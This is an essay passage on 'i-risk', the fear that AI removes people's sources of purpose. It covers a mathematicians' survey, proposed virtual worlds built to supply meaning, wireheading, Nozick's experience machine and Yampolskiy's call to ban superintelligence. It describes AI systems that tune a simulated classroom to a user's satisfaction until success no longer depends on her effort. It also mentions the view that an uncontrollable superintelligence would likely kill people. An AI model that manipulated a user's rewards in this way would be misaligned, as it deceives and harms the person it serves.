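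The newsletter writer Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports more figures from the survey's charts. In the survey, 77% of respondents said AI had made them less motivated to do research, and 10% said it had made them more motivated. Of those who used AI in their research, 55% disliked using it. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

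Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous science. They sent the form to people they knew, who passed it on, and upset mathematicians may have been more likely to fill it in. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released over 700 solutions to open problems. The survey also came before November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

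Besides careers, the survey asked people what they liked best about mathematics and whether they would stay if their main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning everything that helps the community understand a proof once someone has checked it. It did not measure purpose in life, but the respondents' written answers come closer to ikigai. They include counterparts to four of the five ways the composer could lose hers.

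| Way of losing ikigai | What one mathematician wrote |
|---|---|
| The job disappears | A university could give a professor 2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying 40,000 a year for a postdoc |
| The work feels pointless | After two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, AI immediately found a shorter one, and the respondent gave up doing such proofs alone |
| Nobody needs the person | Several professors sent AI-generated proofs to check, which felt like a demotion from collaborator to "machine checker" |
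| The person's own capacity fades | Each time AI explains a paper, working through the next one unaided gets harder |

In mathematics, the pressure that steered people away from what they wanted to do came from other people, such as advisers who expected their students to use AI heavily, rather than from AI itself.

Careers and meaning are hard to separate in these answers, since someone who fears for her job will probably also enjoy her work less. Senior mathematicians have less to fear, so their distress can't be mainly about finding a job. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist who said he cried after OpenAI's October release: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell spoke of "enormous grief" but said he was also exhilarated on some days.

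Some mathematicians think the field can find its purpose elsewhere. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will turn the profession away from priority and publication records and towards understanding, judgment and communication. The MIT mathematics department survey gives this some support. According to DeepTech's Chinese report on the results, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), respondents ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems, but over half would not want to stay if digesting proofs became the main task.

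That looks inconsistent, because digesting proofs is a way of understanding them. Money is part of the explanation, as one respondent doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across it and trust every plank, but you have never touched the rock of the valley below and don't know why the bridge had to be there. For this person, understanding comes from the search, so a finished proof can't replace the search. Others disagreed, and one wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

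In *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), a mathematician writing on the blog Azimuth calls it "a childish attitude" to think that the meaning of life lies in human superiority. This is a fair reply to people who mind only that AI is better than they are. But many of the survey's respondents had lost something more specific, such as the chance to spend three years on a problem without worrying that a machine would solve it first.

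Mathematics differs from chess because only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. A chess player who loses to a computer can still enjoy a game against a friend, but when AI proves a theorem, everyone who had hoped to prove it first loses that chance, although they can still study the proof. Mathematics therefore shows that AI can badly damage a source of ikigai that people love for its own sake. The damage is only months old, so it is too early to know whether mathematicians will recover. Even those who have lost their calling may find ikigai in their families and friends.

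### The proposed warning signs

Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest suicide, drug addiction and social withdrawal as indicators that people lack ikigai. Suicide's part in the Ohsaki deaths gives some basis for including it. But all three have many other causes. Suicide rates also depend on illness, debt and access to lethal means. Addiction depends on which drugs are for sale, and teenagers may withdraw because of bullying at school. If all three rose as AI spread, it would still be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

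The indicators could also miss i-risk altogether. Suicide and addiction are usually signs of severe suffering, which people in an i-risk future by definition don't experience. A town of healthy, sociable people who can't think of anything worth doing might score well on all three indicators.

Asking people about their ikigai directly would be more informative. Researchers could give the Ikigai-9 every year to translators or programmers as AI takes over more of their work, and to people in a trade that AI has barely changed, such as roofers. If ikigai fell among the translators and held steady among the roofers, AI would be a likely cause. The comparison has to start soon, because it needs scores from before the change and a group of workers AI has not yet affected.

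## Proposed remedies: virtual worlds and publicly provided meaning

If AI takes away the activities people live for, it might also create new ones. As their main remedy, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose in their *Mapping* paper that generative AI build virtual worlds, each meant to be the ikigai taishō of one particular person. They take an existing list of five kinds of ikigai taishō and suggest virtual counterparts for each.

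| Kind of ikigai | Virtual counterpart |
|---|---|
| Yarigai (things worth doing) | A forest walk on which you can hear bats and zoom in on tiny insects, or an extinct animal to look after |
| Asobigai (playing) | Conversation, gossip and jokes with artificial characters |
| Hatarakigai (work) | Treating simulated patients, or studying the physics and history of an invented world |
| Manabigai (learning) | A new language that AI makes up for one learner |
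| Oshiegai (teaching) | Simulated pupils |

Games also belong to asobigai, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy leave them out of the plan, along with other entertainment, which they consider often mindless and sometimes addictive. They accept that many people won't like the idea of virtual activities at first, but they see no significant difference between collecting real stamps and collecting items in a virtual world. That seems right for stamps, since most collectors don't intend to mail them. It is less obvious for medicine, because doctors work for the sake of their patients, and a simulated patient may not have any health to improve.

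### A teacher with simulated pupils

The example of the composer's neighbour, who used to teach the children on the street, shows how the system would work. The details are invented, but the steps are Ziesche and Yampolskiy's. She first completes a survey about her interests. The AI system compares her answers with data about many other people and recommends activities that suited people like her, much as a dating app suggests partners. It recommends teaching arithmetic and generates a class of twelve ten-year-olds.

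The system records what she does while she teaches. She hurries through lessons with quick pupils and stays late with a boy who can't follow fractions, so the system puts more children like him in her next class. After a few months she seems restless, so it moves the school to an invented planet, where she has to learn the local way of counting before she can teach it. The system keeps making adjustments until she reaches what Ziesche and Yampolskiy call "perfect bliss".

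The pupils also praise her. People differ in how much social validation they want. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect AI to work out the exact amount for each person, and they predict that the resulting feedback will be "much more rewarding than in the real world". If applause embarrasses the teacher but she loves a quiet thank-you, the boy comes back a week later to thank her.

All of this requires a way to measure ikigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hope that AI will use data from virtual worlds to discover better measures than the Ikigai-9. But the system can only improve what it measures. If it counts long hours in the classroom as success, it will favour whatever keeps the teacher there, even if she finds teaching less and less worthwhile.

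### Personal universes

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) had already proposed something more radical, a separate virtual world for each person, but his aim was to align AI with everyone's values at once. He assumed that researchers would find a way to learn what each person values. Combining those values seemed to him the hardest part, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of two religions that claim the same holy site and won't compromise. In virtual worlds, each could have the site to itself.

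His solution is to give each person a simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI adapts to that person's values alone, so that different people's values don't have to be combined. The universe can be as dangerous or as difficult as the person likes. People could visit each other, or share a universe if they agreed on its values, though a shared universe would suit each of them a little less well and they would need a "divorce" option. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Metaverse*, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite it when they argue that everyone should have access to virtual ikigai.

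Personal universes also offer an answer to i-risk, because a universe made for one person can contain whatever gives that person something to do. For example, a composer can have a town where nobody has heard a string quartet until she writes one.

But she would know that the town was a simulation. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for users to "forget" this through some technology, to avoid solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. That might work, but her happiness would then depend on a false belief, and she could hardly decide to leave a simulation she didn't know she was in. He leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people psychologically. He also admits that measures of users' satisfaction are "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse", a problem that applies to the teacher as well.

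### Wireheading and addiction

An obvious worry about these worlds is that they would amount to wireheading, which means producing the feeling of reward directly, without the activity that normally earns it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that virtual ikigai isn't wireheading because the person has to perform the activity. The teacher, for example, has to explain fractions before anyone thanks her.

It also matters whether the reward depends on how well she teaches, since pressing a button that delivers pleasure is an activity too. If the boy understands fractions only when she explains them clearly, and on some days she fails, what she is doing is a lot like teaching. But if the system detects that her mood is dropping and makes the boy understand at once, she is still explaining fractions, but his success no longer depends on her explanation. A system that adjusts everything to maximise her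 satisfaction could easily end up doing this, especially if she can't tell the difference.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy also imagine brain-machine interfaces that reward virtual activities with sensory pleasure, and they defend these in the same way. The defence is weaker for these interfaces, because they could deliver the pleasure even if the lesson went badly.

Their reply about addiction is circular. They concede that people feel a persistent urge to pursue an ikigai, as addicts do, but say that ikigai activities have no negative consequences. If an ikigai is harmless by definition, then a virtual classroom that harms the teacher isn't an ikigai, but she can't use the definition to predict whether it will harm her. Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that long hours in a virtual world leave less time for exercise, and perhaps for sleep and a healthy diet. They recommend balancing online and offline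 life, but the process they describe includes no step that gets the teacher to go offline.

Online games can be highly addictive, and some countries have opened treatment centres, according to Gradient Institute's *caution metaverse ahead*. Most users of virtual worlds would probably be fine. Franke (2024), in *Two Metaverse Dystopias*, cites research suggesting that only a minority of people become addicted to social networks, and mixed findings on whether using them harms mental health. But a world that AI has fitted to one person's tastes may be harder to leave than a social network. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call addiction an overlooked risk of AI. The *Mapping* paper proposes personalised content as its remedy but explicitly leaves addiction to it undiscussed. Researchers could test a virtual classroom on retired teachers and check whether they slept less, saw less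 of their friends or found it hard to go a week without it.

### Can a simulated pupil need a teacher?

The three Ikigai-9 statements about being useful to others measure what a person believes or feels. In a virtual world, artificial characters would provide the feedback that supports those beliefs. Someone who teaches a convincing artificial pupil can therefore score higher even if nobody needs her.

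If the boy isn't sentient, nobody is worse off when the teacher stays in bed. The system can pause the class, and no child will grow up unable to do fractions. The teacher may feel needed, but she isn't, since the boy struggles only because the system made him that way, and it could remove his difficulty in a second.

If the digital child is sentient, he may really need the retired teacher's help. But then AI has created a child who struggles with fractions, and has withheld help it could easily give, so that she has something to do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy don't claim to know whether sentient digital minds are possible. They say such characters would be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally, and that people must not harm them. Designing the characters to be needy seems hard to reconcile with respecting those interests.

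Simulated characters are less of a problem for someone who wants to explore an invented planet or learn its language, because those activities don't depend on being needed. A virtual world would be a much poorer substitute for people who live for teaching or nursing.

Sharing the virtual world with other people could solve the problem. Danaher argues in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* that a meaningful life requires both a feeling of fulfilment and some positive difference to the world, and that people can have both in virtual worlds, for example by making real friends and helping each other with their problems. The teacher could meet this standard by teaching her planet's way of counting to forty other retired people, some of whom might prefer her to an AI tutor. But real pupils also turn up late, get bored and drop out, so a virtual world that leaves them free to be themselves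 can't suit her perfectly.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people should not plug in for life, because they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. As Franke recounts, Nozick later added that being alone in the illusion was part of what made it distressing, because people want to share their connection to reality with others.

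The teacher is better off than the person in Nozick's tank in that she decides what to say in each lesson, whereas the machine plays experiences chosen in advance. But she is still alone with her simulated pupils, and if technicians made her forget that they were simulated, she would also be wrong about where she was.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy answer the objection that virtual activities are meaningless by quoting the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Reality+* (2022) that there is no good reason to expect virtual life to lack meaning and value. This supports them less than it seems to, because Chalmers, as Franke explains, is mostly concerned with virtual worlds that many people share. He also accepts that long-term virtual life could be poorer without nature, history, and perhaps birth and death, although he thinks new benefits could make up for this. Franke worries that shared worlds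 might gradually become solitary, because people may prefer flattery from artificial characters to hard truths from each other. The worlds proposed in the *Mapping* paper would have this problem from the start, because their design includes characters "perfectly adjusted" to the user.

Most professional philosophers side with Nozick. In a survey Franke cites, 76.9% would not enter the experience machine and 13.3% would. The survey doesn't show whether those who declined object to the unreality or the loneliness. The respondents also presumably had work and friends to give up. Someone in an i-risk future who can't think of anything worth doing would give up much less by entering, and might reasonably choose differently.

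Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023), in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, criticise Danaher's vision of a virtual utopia without mentioning i-risk. They draw on buen vivir ("good living"), a philosophy with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures that treats people, society and nature as interdependent. They argue that a virtual utopia would add to environmental damage, cut people off further from nature and make human relationships depend on technology. The amount of environmental damage would depend on the source of the electricity. The dependence on technology is a more serious problem for a remedy for i-risk. Unlike a gardener, someone whose only ikigai is in a virtual world could lose it overnight if a company shut down its servers.

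### Unconditional basic meaning

It therefore matters who runs the virtual worlds. In the *Mapping* paper, Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggested making virtual ikigai a digital public good, with laws to ensure everyone has access, to help reduce global inequality. In January 2026 they proposed "unconditional basic meaning", under which governments would give every citizen access to AI-made virtual worlds designed to provide purpose. The name recalls unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but basic meaning would replace lost purpose rather than lost wages.

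Ziesche and Yampolskiy distrust companies as providers of virtual worlds, with good reason. A company that earned money from the hours people spent in its worlds would have an incentive to keep them there longer than is good for them. Franke cites reports that social media platforms already make keeping users online a very high priority.

A government would have less reason to do this, but it would have its own temptations. It would need detailed records of what each citizen lives for to match people with virtual activities, and it could steer people towards purposes that suited it. It might also welcome its critics spending their time on a simulated revolution instead of protesting.

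The comparison with basic income is also limited because money is useful to almost anyone, and people decide for themselves how to spend it. An ikigai has to suit the person, as Kamiya stressed. Even if a government guarantees access to virtual worlds, it can't ensure that anyone will find them worth living for.

Governments could also support purpose outside virtual worlds. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) criticises proposals such as basic income for being purely material, since jobs also give people status, daily structure and a collective purpose. It reports that volunteering, hobbies, formal care roles and state-provided jobs can all raise wellbeing. The teacher could spend her mornings reading to people in a care home, who would miss her if she didn't come. This seems a better first step than simulated pupils, at least while people still want company. Citizens of Gulf states who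 had long relied on state-provided jobs became vulnerable when economic conditions changed, and people who relied on the state for basic meaning could become vulnerable in the same way.

### Not building superintelligence

On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He thinks a pause would not be enough because nobody will ever be able to control such a system. He would still allow narrow AI, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold, so that people could use it to cure diseases.

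Yampolskiy didn't base the ban on i-risk. When the host, Nate Hagens, asked where people would find meaning without work, Yampolskiy mentioned the risk but then played it down. Retirees don't have to work, he said, and they can socialise or go fishing. In virtual worlds, he added, people could explore universes and meet aliens. "I don't think we're going to be bored," he concluded. He had sounded much gloomier on Fridman's podcast in 2024.

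A ban would prevent the most complete form of i-risk, in which AI is better than everyone at everything. It would probably also slow the loss of existing sources of ikigai and give people more time to find others. But it would not stop the loss, since narrow AI can replace people too. Even Yampolskiy's protein-folding model could take away work that some biologists loved.

The ban would also rule out personal universes as he described them in 2019, since a superintelligence would have to run them. He assumed then that it would be well aligned, but he now doubts that people can have both a controlled superintelligence and the free labour it would provide. If he is right, i-risk in its full form is unlikely ever to arise, because people will either refrain from building superintelligence and keep some useful work, or build it and probably die. He told Hagens that a future in which machines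 do all the work and people are still alive would be "one of the best outcomes".
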